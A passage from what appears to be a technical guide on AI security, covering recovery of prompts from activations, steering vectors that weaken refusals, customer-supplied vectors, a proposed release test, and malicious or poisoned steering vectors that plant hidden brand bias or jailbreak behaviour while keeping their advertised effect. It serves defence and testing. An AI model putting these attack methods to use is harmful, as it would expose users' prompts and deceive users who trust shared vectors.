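Light noise leaves most of the text recoverable, and heavy noise ruins the model. Ordinary compression, which keeps the 256 directions in which the activations vary most, barely hinders the attacker. The trained adapter, a small added network that learns to discard information about the prompt, offers a better compromise, but an attacker still recovers more than half the tokens. The paper's comparison of defences gives 51.0% for the adapter, which matches the result for the adversary used to train it. The 53.7% above comes from an attacker trained afresh.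 The gap is larger for airline reviews, where the training adversary recovers 50.8% and the new attacker 63.4%.

Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama-3-8B. When they randomly deleted at least 70% of the activations' entries, the model did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, but the recovered text still resembled the original. *Hidden No More*, a later version of the study by Thomas and colleagues, also reports that their attack still works against noise-based defences.

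However, these experiments may overstate how much noise would hinder research, because the server had to finish the model's computation with the noisy activations. A provider that exports activations for study can add noise only to the exported copy, so its users would notice nothing. How much the noise hinders the researcher then depends on whether the pattern under study is strong enough to detect despite the noise.

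### How much data activations take up

Providers can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold a model, mainly to stop someone from copying the weights. Activations complicate such limits because they are large. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, such as Llama-3.3-70B, produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 residual-stream numbers for each token, or about 1.3 MB at two bytes per number. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at the same precision, so the activations for about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, take up as much space as the weights.

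Suppose Larkfield's model has these dimensions and the company limits outgoing data from its research server to 1 GB a day. Copying out the weights would take 140 days, which would give Larkfield time to notice. The same limit restricts researchers as follows.

| What the researcher exports | Size per token | Tokens per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 763 |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | 61,000 |
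| One computed score | 2 bytes | 500 million |

A researcher who wants activations from every layer can export them for only about a page and a half of text a day. If Larkfield raised the limit enough to cover a novel in a day, a thief could copy the entire model in the same time. Larkfield therefore can't distinguish the researcher from the thief by volume alone. The limit must also apply to the server as a whole, because if each of the steering tool's 13 users could export 1 GB a day, someone who controlled all their accounts could remove the weights in 11 days.

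A volume limit does little to protect users' privacy. The activations for a 50-token prompt at one layer take up about 0.8 MB, so more than 1,200 such prompts would fit within Larkfield's daily limit. Protecting users requires controlling which activations leave and whose text produced those activations.

### Choosing limits that researchers can work with

The simplest way to limit log-probabilities is to return fewer of them. Customers who only want to know how confident the model is in its answer will rarely miss the rest, but evaluators lose more. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities let evaluators measure a model's abilities with less random variation. If a model has a 0.01% chance of starting its reply with a particular word, an evaluator who can only sample replies will see that word about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can see the word's log-probability (−9.21)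 needs only one request, but a list of the top five tokens would almost certainly omit that word.

Short lists also make it harder to identify a model. In one test, Finlayson and colleagues needed a ranking of the top 2,481 tokens to tell Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version. A provider could reasonably give customers a few scores and reserve longer lists for vetted evaluators.

Rounding has little effect on legitimate users, since rounding a log-probability to two decimal places changes the implied probability by at most about 0.5%. It probably doesn't provide much protection either, because small errors can average out over many queries. For activations, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that recovery still succeeds if the error in each token's activations is less than half the distance to the nearest alternative. Both they and Dong and colleagues found that rounding the model's weights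 barely affected recovery, but neither group tested rounding the exported activations. Providers should treat rounding as a supplement to other limits.

Returning only computed results provides more protection. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run analyses on the developer's system without copying the model's parameters. A researcher might submit a small classifier that reads activations and get back one score per prompt. This suits researchers who know what they want to measure, but it slows exploratory work, which often begins with looking through raw activations for patterns nobody predicted. The provider must also inspect the submitted code or strictly limit the size of its output, because a program could return the activations themselves labeled as a summary. Secure evaluation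 environments can enforce these rules.

A provider should protect any activations it keeps as carefully as the prompts that produced them. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that GPT-2's activations are as sensitive as the original text, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that systems that store or transmit activations should have the same data-protection obligations as systems that handle prompts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights do not contain personal data, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this reasoning concerns training data and doesn't cover activations computed from a user's request.

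When a user deletes a conversation, the provider should also delete any activations saved from it, including those in researchers' folders and temporary caches. To do this, the provider needs a record of which request produced each file. Deletion can also prevent researchers from repeating an old experiment on the same data. Larkfield could avoid much of this difficulty by running its steering tool on public or invented text. The saved activations would then expose no customer's words, and researchers could keep them as long as they needed. Studies of how customers use the model would still need real prompts. For those, Larkfield could save a single layer, set a deletion date and keep the files on its own servers.

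## Testing safety when a model is steered

Limits on read access keep secrets from leaking, but steering needs other precautions because a vector with a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals, as the "Portuguese" feature did. Suppose a provider steers its public model to write more formally. Users can't see or change the vector, but all of them, including those who want harmful answers, talk to the altered model. Outside evaluators who steer a test copy don't expose the public to this risk.

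### What ordinary steering did to refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Steering Externalities*, using two vectors built from harmless data. One made a model more willing to answer, and the other made it reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. They tested the vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, and both had the intended effect. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of Llama-2's answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%.

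The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Even without a jailbreak, the attack success rate (the share of requests a model complies with) rose from 2% to 38.5% for Llama-3 with the compliance vector, and from 0% to 11.5% for Llama-2 with the JSON vector. Adding an automated jailbreak raised it to 95% for Llama-2 and 93.5% for Gemma with the compliance vector. The attacker only had to send prompts and read the replies.

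The success rates above 80% come from a jailbreak that already worked 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2, so the compliance vector added 18 percentage points and the JSON vector about 12. The compliance vector raised the success rates of two much weaker jailbreaks from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. The JSON vector raised the first of these from 10% to 14%, but the researchers used only 50 requests in this test, so the difference is seven successes instead of five. The results without a jailbreak are more worrying for a provider, because they show the steered model failing to refuse people who simply ask. The version of *Steering Externalities* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also covers vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

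Steering can also make a model harder to attack. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward traits such as sycophancy and openness. They tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, alone and with two simple jailbreak templates, at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Without a template, the attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. Across all the tests, it rose by up to 57 points with some vectors and fell by up to 50 with others. The name of the trait was a poor predictor of the result. Steering toward sycophancy generally helped the attacker, as one might expect, but steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made the models refuse more often.

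Steering can make a model less safe even when the vector has no particular meaning. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 random directions on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before steering, the models refused every request in JailbreakBench. Random steering raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Across all 100 requests, the average was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama, the rate was 13% on requests about fraud and 0.1% on those about economic harm.

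The researchers chose moderate strengths for this test. At the strength they used, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%. A company therefore can't rely on nonsensical output to detect a dangerous setting.

The three studies used different steering strengths and different AI judges, and Xiong and colleagues also used a different set of requests from the other two, so the percentages don't show which kind of vector is worst. The judges also make mistakes. When Korznikov and colleagues had people review 100 responses that their judge had classed as harmful, six were safe. That review didn't measure how many harmful responses the judge had missed.

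### Measuring overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the changes they saw to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. A defender can measure this overlap. The first step is to estimate the refusal direction, r, by the same subtraction of averages that produces a steering vector, with harmful requests as the first set and harmless ones as the second. The defender then computes the cosine similarity between r and the steering vector v:

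cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| × |r|)

Here v · r means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |v| and |r| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The formality vector in the earlier three-number example was v = (0.8, −0.2, 0). Suppose that model's activations average (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) over harmful requests and (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) over harmless ones. Then r = (−0.3, 0.4, 0), which has a length of 0.5, while v has a length of about 0.82. The overlap is

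v · r = 0.8 × (−0.3) + (−0.2) × 0.4 + 0 × 0 = −0.32

cos(v, r) = −0.32 / (0.82 × 0.5) ≈ −0.78

The formality vector points largely away from refusal. To see the effect on a particular request, the defender can divide r by its length, which gives (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and use the result to score activations. A harmful request with the activation (0.3, 0.6, −0.1) scores 0.30. Steering it with α = 0.5 produces (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), which scores −0.02. If this model refused whenever the score was above 0.1, making it more formal would have stopped it from refusing this request.

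Xiong and colleagues offer similar arithmetic as a partial explanation of their own results. They also found that steering changed the model's word choices most in the first few tokens of an answer, which usually determine whether it refuses or complies. This may be why a formatting vector can affect safety, since an answer that opens with a JSON bracket skips the apology that usually begins a refusal.

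In five of the six models that Li and colleagues tested, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how different steering vectors affected one of the jailbreak templates. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained 2%. Vectors that pointed toward refusal also made the Qwen models reject many more harmless requests, while vectors that pointed away made the models more compliant.

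### Why low overlap does not clear a vector

Korznikov and colleagues found harmful vectors that have almost no overlap with the refusal direction. They tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions that people can often label. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in a model of this width (4,096 numbers) typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. Yet the most harmful feature, labeled as relating to modal verbs, stopped the model from refusing 35 of the 100 requests.

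Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give further reason for doubt. They measured how steering toward each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the effect on refusal. Part of the problem is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

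These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues if opposing the refusal direction is only one of several ways to weaken refusals. Some of the vectors in their study strongly opposed that direction, so overlap with it could explain much of the effect. The most harmful features in the other study barely overlapped with it. A provider can reject a vector early because it clearly opposes the refusal direction, but it shouldn't approve one because the overlap is small.

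A list of banned features doesn't solve the problem either, because whether a feature causes harm depends on the request. Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that broke a request in one category often didn't break requests in others, and they conclude that a provider can't screen features with a few harmful prompts. If a feature breaks five requests out of 100, a check with ten of those 100 requests, chosen at random, will miss it 58% of the time. It's unclear how many of the 1,000 features broke five or more requests, since the paper gives this number as 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. A ban on every feature that broke at least one request would remove 817 of the 1,000, and would still miss any that fail only on requests outside these 100.

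### Repairing a steering vector

A provider can remove the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction, but this solves only part of the problem, because overlap is not the whole cause. When Li and colleagues did this with real vectors, the effect of steering on the attack success rate typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. In the three-number example, the removal turns (0.8, −0.2, 0) into (0.416, 0.312, 0). The new vector is perpendicular to r, but its push on the first number falls by almost half, so the model may be less formal than with the original vector.

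Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried a different repair. They trained a direction to remove instead of assuming which one caused the harm. The training rewarded refusing harmful requests, and penalised refusing harmless ones and losing the intended effect. The table shows attack success rates at a steering strength of 1, across three steered traits and seven attack conditions.

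| Setting | Qwen2.5-7B, mean (worst) | Qwen2.5-14B, mean (worst) | Llama-3.1-8B, mean (worst) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

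The learned repair brought all three models close to their original safety or improved on it, including under three kinds of attack left out of its training. It mostly kept the intended effect of steering, although that effect fell to around 75% of its original size when Qwen2.5-14B was steered in the positive direction. The refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. This is the best published result of the repairs discussed here, but Llama's worst case was still almost twice its baseline.

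Xiong and colleagues report early success with the simpler approach of including harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector. Pushing the model toward refusal on every request is a poor substitute. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that this can achieve high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worsens answers to harmless ones.

### Letting customers supply vectors

So far, only the provider has controlled the vector. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers should let customers submit vectors as well as text. These vectors would enter before the model's first layer. In a sentiment classification test with Llama-3-8B, learned vectors kept improving as the researchers added training examples, while optimised text prompts soon stopped improving. Customers could also adapt a model this way without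 retraining it.

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can send queries and see the outputs but has no access to weights, activations or gradients. They assume that the provider limits and monitors queries as it would for text. They argue that the attacker can learn only from the model's outputs, and that sending vectors instead of text doesn't make those outputs reveal more. Vectors may help an attacker find a weakness faster, in their view, but create no fundamentally new attack surface. The researchers say they have no formal proof that the risks of vectors and text are equal.

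This argument is reasonable for how much information can leak, but much weaker for refusals, where speed matters a great deal. If an attacker needs a million text prompts to find a jailbreak but only a hundred vectors, a query limit that stops the text search will not stop the vector search. A vector also doesn't have to correspond to any word, so a prompt filter would have no text to check.

The threat model does not cover changes to internal layers. Korznikov and colleagues tested an attacker who could add vectors to an internal layer and see the outputs, but had no access to weights, gradients or token scores. With the attacker's vector, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 50.4% of requests that the attacker had not used to prepare the vector, about twice the rate for random vectors. Falcon3-7B complied with 63.4%, compared with 5.7% for random vectors. The researchers also used a public steering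 service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. At the service's default settings, a feature labelled "brand identity" led Llama-3.1-8B to comply with several harmful requests.

The case for input vectors therefore does not justify letting customers steer internal layers. Providers should also test how input vectors affect refusals before offering them, because Yang and colleagues measured their usefulness but not their safety.

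### Using internal changes to limit access

Changes inside a model can also restrict what it does. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes "least-privilege language models". Least privilege is the rule that each user gets only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The paper applies this rule to the model's own computation. A monitor collects signals about a request, such as its apparent risk. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level, g, and an enforcer limits the model's computation to that level.

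The enforcer relies on writing each large weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W(g) = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + piece g

The model uses only the first few pieces at a low setting of g and all of them at the highest, where it recovers its full abilities. Each setting includes all the pieces used at lower settings, so raising g never removes a computation. Deleting pieces from an ordinary model would badly damage it, so the researchers first train the model to work at many different settings.

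Rauba and colleagues tested the idea on very small models. At moderate settings, Pythia-1B could still solve easy bracket-matching problems but failed more of the hard ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they suppressed knowledge of chemistry, or of chemistry and biology together, while largely preserving accuracy in other subjects. The main experiments measured accuracy rather than resistance to attack, and they acknowledge that clever prompting or later fine-tuning may recover the suppressed abilities.

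This design adds a control that someone has to guard. The complete model stays on the server, so anyone who can set g to its maximum can use all of it. An attacker might achieve the same result without access to the setting, by making a dangerous request look routine to the monitor. The operator could also abuse the control. Rauba and colleagues warn of hidden censorship and discriminatory tiers of access, and recommend transparency, monitoring and adversarial testing.

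A provider should treat the privilege setting as write access to the model. Customers should not be able to override it through their requests, and the system should fall back to a low privilege level if the monitor fails. The people whose access the allocator limits should not be able to edit its rules. Lower settings need separate safety tests, because removing pieces of the weights could weaken the model's refusals as well as its knowledge of chemistry.

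### From small open models to frontier models

The steering experiments described here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, some of which, such as Llama-2, date from 2023. Frontier models have generally had more safety training. Their providers also check requests and answers with separate filters, which steering does not change. A commercial service might therefore block some of the harmful answers that these studies counted as successes.

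Larger models are not reliably safer under steering, however. In the Qwen2.5 family, Li and colleagues found that larger models started with lower attack success rates but changed more under steering. The same amount of overlap also had a larger effect at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. This trend comes from one family and may not continue. The attack that Korznikov and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-70B worked poorly on Qwen2.5-32B.

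The percentages therefore can't predict what will happen to a particular frontier model. Steering is still a concern because it adds numbers to the same residual stream that the model uses to decide whether to refuse. A provider can find out how much this matters by testing its own model, which costs far less than training it.

### A release test

Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat a steering vector like a software patch and to attack the steered model themselves before release. The test should cover the exact configuration the public will use, including the model version, the vector, the layers, the token positions and any standing instructions. Every check should also run on the unsteered model, so the provider can tell which failures are new.

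Suppose Larkfield, the fictional provider from earlier, wants to connect its steering tool to the public service to make answers more formal, with α = 0.5. It could run the following checks. The limits are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Check | What to run | What should block release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harmful requests | At least 400 requests across all categories of harm | A possible rise in attack success of more than 2 points, or any repeatable new failure in the most dangerous categories |
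| Jailbreaks | The same requests with several types of attack, including one that adapts to the steered model | A possible rise of more than 2 points for any one type |
| False refusals | At least 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | A rise of more than 3 points |
| General ability | A standard test and samples of customers' usual tasks | A fall of more than 1 point |
| Other behaviour | Tests of honesty, bias, privacy and following instructions | Any decline that would block a new model |
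| Intended effect | Comparison with a written instruction to be formal | No clear advantage over the instruction |

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses similar core measurements: attack success, refusals of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, and accuracy on MMLU. The wider behavioural tests are included because steering can affect behaviour unrelated to its purpose. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors for writing insecure code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions. The last check matters because a written instruction can often achieve the same effect without changing the activations. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that even a deliberately corrupted vector can keep its advertised effect, so passing this check is not evidence of safety.

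It isn't practical for Larkfield to measure every possible side effect. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 steered responses per model to measure them for their 67 behaviours. They also developed a way to forecast side effects from unsteered responses alone. For the side effects it ranked as largest, the forecast was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Larkfield could use such a forecast to choose additional tests, but not to skip the ones in the table.

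The planned strength is 0.5, so Larkfield should run the checks at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The weaker settings matter because harm doesn't always grow with strength. In one test by Korznikov and colleagues, harmful compliance in Falcon3-7B peaked at a middle strength, and stronger steering made the answers incoherent. If the tool accepts negative strengths, Larkfield must test those too, because Li and Kasneci found that steering Llama-3.1-8B in either direction could weaken its refusals. The software should then reject any strength outside the tested range, including one set in an individual request.

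The word "possible" in the table allows for chance. Suppose that, out of 400 harmful requests, the steered model complies with ten that the original refused and refuses two that the original answered. The attack success rate has risen by 8/400, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. The true rise could well exceed the limit, so Larkfield should not release the model. If the counts were three and two instead, the rise would be 0.25 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.3, and the model would pass. Jailbreak results usually vary more, so a clear answer may require more than 400 requests.

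Larkfield should apply the limit to each type of attack separately, because an average can hide a serious failure. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, the original vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate to 12.5%, but the worst combination of trait and attack reached 51.2%.

If the vector fails, Larkfield can reduce its strength, repair it or go back to a written instruction. The steered model has to pass the whole test again whenever Larkfield changes the vector, its strength, the layers or the underlying model. After a repair, Larkfield should preferably test with harmful requests that nobody used in making the repair.

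## Checking steering vectors obtained from others

Larkfield's release test assumes that the company built its own vector and knows what went into it. Many people instead download a vector that a stranger made. Steering vectors are easy for anyone to share, including attackers, because they are small files that work without retraining.

### What people share and what they trust

A steering package can contain the vector, the pairs of contrasting texts used to compute it, a recommended strength, and a plug-in that adds the vector to the model's activations. Often users get only the vector. Hugging Face's *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, for example, is a collection of ready-made files that can make a model's fiction darker or more chaotic ("control vector" is another name for a steering vector). Users apply them with llama.cpp, a program for running models, by adding an option to the launch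 command. According to the page, llama.cpp silently loads only the first of several vectors if their layer numbers don't match, so even a file that isn't malicious can have an unexpected result.

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* lists ready-made vectors for Llama-3, Mistral-Large and several other open models, though it notes that people share far fewer vectors than whole models. Someone who loads a shared vector trusts that it came from the named maker, that opening the file won't run hidden code, and that the texts used to make the vector teach only the advertised behaviour. If the package includes a plug-in, the user also trusts that the plug-in only applies the vector.

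### An audit of eight steering libraries

In October 2026, *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* reported an audit of eight open-source steering libraries and distribution platforms. None checked a digital signature or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. All eight let plug-ins read and write the residual stream at any layer, with no limit on the size of the change. None logged what a plug-in did or monitored the activations for anomalies while the model ran. The libraries did differ in other ways:

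| Library | File format | Can loading a file run code? | Can a plug-in reach other files? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| steering-vectors | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch file | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |
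| llama.cpp control vectors | GGUF | No | No |

The software that loads steering vectors may be signed even when the vectors are not. For example, the *vLLM-lens* page on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, includes a signed record that links each release to its source code. This lets users verify the tool, but not the vectors it applies.

The researchers then tested an attack in which a plug-in's maker could study open models and upload files, but didn't know which model a user would run or what the user would ask. On five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the malicious plug-in biased brand recommendations with up to 97.8% success and still refused harmful requests, the safety function it advertised.

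This success rate counts every answer that mentioned the chosen brand in response to a neutral shopping question, including mentions the model would have made anyway. The 97.8% is for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B, which mentioned the brand in 26.7% of answers without the plug-in. Across all six brands and five models, the plug-in raised the mention rate by 18 to 87 percentage points. It also raised every model's refusal rate on harmful requests, to between 96% and 100%, so a user who tested only the advertised function would have found that it worked.

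The researchers also built a defence that suppresses abnormal changes to activations at run time. They report that it reduced the attack's success by 80% in the configuration they tested, but they do not break down the results by model or show how the defence affects benign steering vectors. A provider would need to know both before using it.

### Poisoning the source texts

The June 2026 study *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* tested an attack that needs no malicious plug-in. The attacker alters the texts used to compute a vector, then shares them along with the vector and a recommended strength. The attacker needs the target model's weights, so the attack applies to open models.

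The researchers tested vectors that made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or in bold. Changing 4–6% of the tokens in each set of 20 text pairs made the models comply with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 points more than with vectors from the original texts at the same strength. The intended effect changed by at most 7 points in six of the eight cases and became stronger in the other two. The lowercase vector for Gemma had barely worked even before the attack.

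The edits looked like ordinary paraphrases, so reading the texts gave little warning. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any that looked harmful or tampered with, and it flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those were versions of one prompt about how a refrigerator works. The same check flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts and none of the clean texts, so the auditor was working properly.

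### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Both attacks are laboratory demonstrations on small open models. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using a malicious steering vector against real users. However, such an attack could have gone unnoticed, because the audited libraries keep no logs that would reveal it.

The nearest known case involved ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that became the top trending repository on Hugging Face. Its instructions told users to run a loading script, which fetched password-stealing software on Windows computers. The function that did this had a name suggesting it verified the files' integrity. Before Hugging Face removed the repository, it showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours,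 although HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the number.

Attackers have already used false identities and code that runs when a file is loaded. The first two checks below target these methods. Hidden changes to a model's behaviour are harder to detect, and the danger they pose is so far less proven.

### Source and signature

A user should first confirm who made the package and that nobody has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that allows both checks by signing a single list of hashes, which can cover model weights, configuration files and datasets. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Makers of steering libraries could use the same standard to sign a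 vector together with its source texts and recommended settings.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying a package's signature right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it. This would catch either attack if someone had tampered with a trusted maker's package or impersonated that maker, but not if the attacker published the package under their own name, because their signature would be valid. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it ties the package to an identity, so users who discover a bad vector know which other packages to distrust.

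### A format that cannot run code

Pickle is a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. JSON and GGUF are designed to store data, and a user can set the loading software to refuse anything else. The user also needs to check what the loader does, because the audit lists EasySteer as able to run code on loading even though it records the library's formats as GGUF and JSON.

This check would stop the brand-recommendation plug-in in the form the researchers tested, because its logic started when the file loaded. An attacker could still put a biased vector in a data-only file, but would have trouble preserving the advertised safety function. When the researchers combined the brand bias and the safety function by simple addition, the model mentioned the brand in 73% to 80% of answers but refused only 56% to 68% of harmful requests, compared with 100% for the full plug-in.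 A basic test of the safety function would probably have exposed the drop in refusals.

The check would miss the poisoned texts entirely, since the resulting vector is an ordinary list of numbers.

Restricted loading modes are a weaker alternative to refusing pickle files. PyTorch, which many of these libraries depend on, has a mode that is supposed to load only weights. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records a flaw in that mode that let a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2026, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

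### Rebuilding the vector

A user who has the source texts can read them, compute the vector on their own copy of the model and compare the result with the downloaded file. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the downloaded vector did not come from those texts with the stated method. The developer Simon Willison calls such vectors "surprisingly easy" to create, and llama.cpp includes a tool for creating them, *cvector-generator*.

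Rebuilding the vector would defeat the brand-recommendation attack if the user then discarded the plug-in and applied the new vector with trusted software. It would not detect the poisoned texts. That study assumed that users would rebuild the vector, and the rebuilt copy would match because the harm comes from the texts themselves. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes a related problem in document search, where a valid signature does not show that a vector represents its supposed text. Rebuilding a steering vector does show that it came from the stated texts, but the user still has to judge whether those texts are safe.

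A robust average of the texts' activations, which gives less weight to examples far from the rest, might limit the harm from corrupted texts. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted a share of the text pairs used to steer three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering mostly still worked until they had corrupted 10% to 20% of the pairs. Beyond that, pairs chosen to teach another behaviour did the most damage and could also introduce that behaviour. The robust average removed much of the harm unless the two behaviours were closely related.

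These percentages don't contradict the 4–6% in the poisoning study, because Anderson and colleagues' figures are shares of whole pairs and the 4–6% is a share of tokens. The poisoned sets had about 120 edits across 40 texts, an average of three per text. If most texts moved slightly in the same direction, there would be few outliers for a robust average to discount. Neither study tested a robust average against edits spread this way.

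Writing new texts to build a steering vector is safer than inspecting someone else's. The poisoning study used only 20 pairs of texts per vector, which a person could write in an afternoon. Writing new texts doesn't help with vectors taken from a sparse autoencoder, because the user depends on an autoencoder that someone else trained. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concerns attacks on these autoencoders.

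### Tests on harmful and unrelated requests

Harmful requests are the best way to test for the poisoned texts. If a vector makes a model comply with 20% of such requests, the lowest rate in the study, the model will comply with at least one of 20 randomly chosen requests about 99% of the time. The user should still run the full release test before offering the vector to the public, since benign vectors can weaken refusals too.

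Measuring overlap with the refusal direction also worked well against this attack. The clean vectors had cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10 with that direction, while the poisoned ones had similarities between −0.59 and −0.22. Removing the overlap reversed 82% of the added harm on average and changed the intended effect by at most 9 points. In the strongest Llama case, the researchers simulated an attacker who kept the overlap below 0.10 to avoid detection. That attacker achieved only 3% of the original increase in harmful compliance.

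This repair helped much less with the benign vectors discussed earlier, probably because the poisoning works mainly through the refusal direction, while ordinary side effects often don't. A low overlap is therefore evidence only against this kind of poisoning.

Tests on harmful requests would miss the brand-recommendation plug-in, which improved refusals. Tests on unrelated requests could catch it, but only if they included shopping questions and the user compared the answers with and without the plug-in. Small biases would be hard to see. In the weakest case, Adidas on Qwen-2.5-14B, mentions rose from 53% to 71%. With 45 questions, that is 32 mentions instead of 24, which could easily be chance. The user also has to cover many topics if they don't know which product or opinion an attacker might promote.

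A more formal test measures whether a vector's effect is specific to its label. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector with other vectors on Qwen3-14B, after adjusting their strengths so that all of them changed the answers to neutral prompts by the same amount. The vector outperformed 320 random directions, but four of another 320 vectors, built from the same examples with the labels randomly flipped, had a larger effect. Those four pointed in much the same direction as the original (cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93), so the comparison couldn't cleanly distinguish their effects from the original's. Such a test can expose a mislabelled vector, but vectors from either attack might pass it because both attacks preserved the advertised effect.

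### Limits on what a plug-in may touch

The user can also restrict steering to a chosen range of layers, and the Debian manual for llama.cpp lists an option for this. vLLM-Lens lets callers choose the layers and strength in each request, so an operator who offers it to others should fix those settings on the server.

Layer limits would miss both attacks as tested, because each used one layer for both the advertised effect and the harmful one. They would catch only a version that needed a forbidden layer. A limit on vector size wouldn't help much against the poisoned texts either, because in seven of the eight cases the poisoned vector was between 4% shorter and 20% longer than the clean one.

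The limits are still worth setting, because a plug-in that can read every layer could collect activations and expose users' prompts. The operator should also block the plug-in's access to the internet and to files it doesn't need. Code running inside the model's process can often get around a setting in the steering library, so the operating system should enforce these restrictions.

If Larkfield wanted to use someone else's published vector, for example one that makes answers shorter, it could avoid much of this work by writing its own text pairs and applying the resulting vector with its existing tool. It would still have to run the release test, but it wouldn't need to trust a stranger's texts or code.

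## Screening fine-tuning jobs

Someone who downloads a steering vector has to trust a stranger's file. A provider with a fine-tuning API has a similar problem on a larger scale, because it trains its own model on files from many strangers. But the provider also has more control, since it can turn customers away, refuse their data, choose how to train, test the resulting model and monitor how customers use it.

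### The 2023 finding

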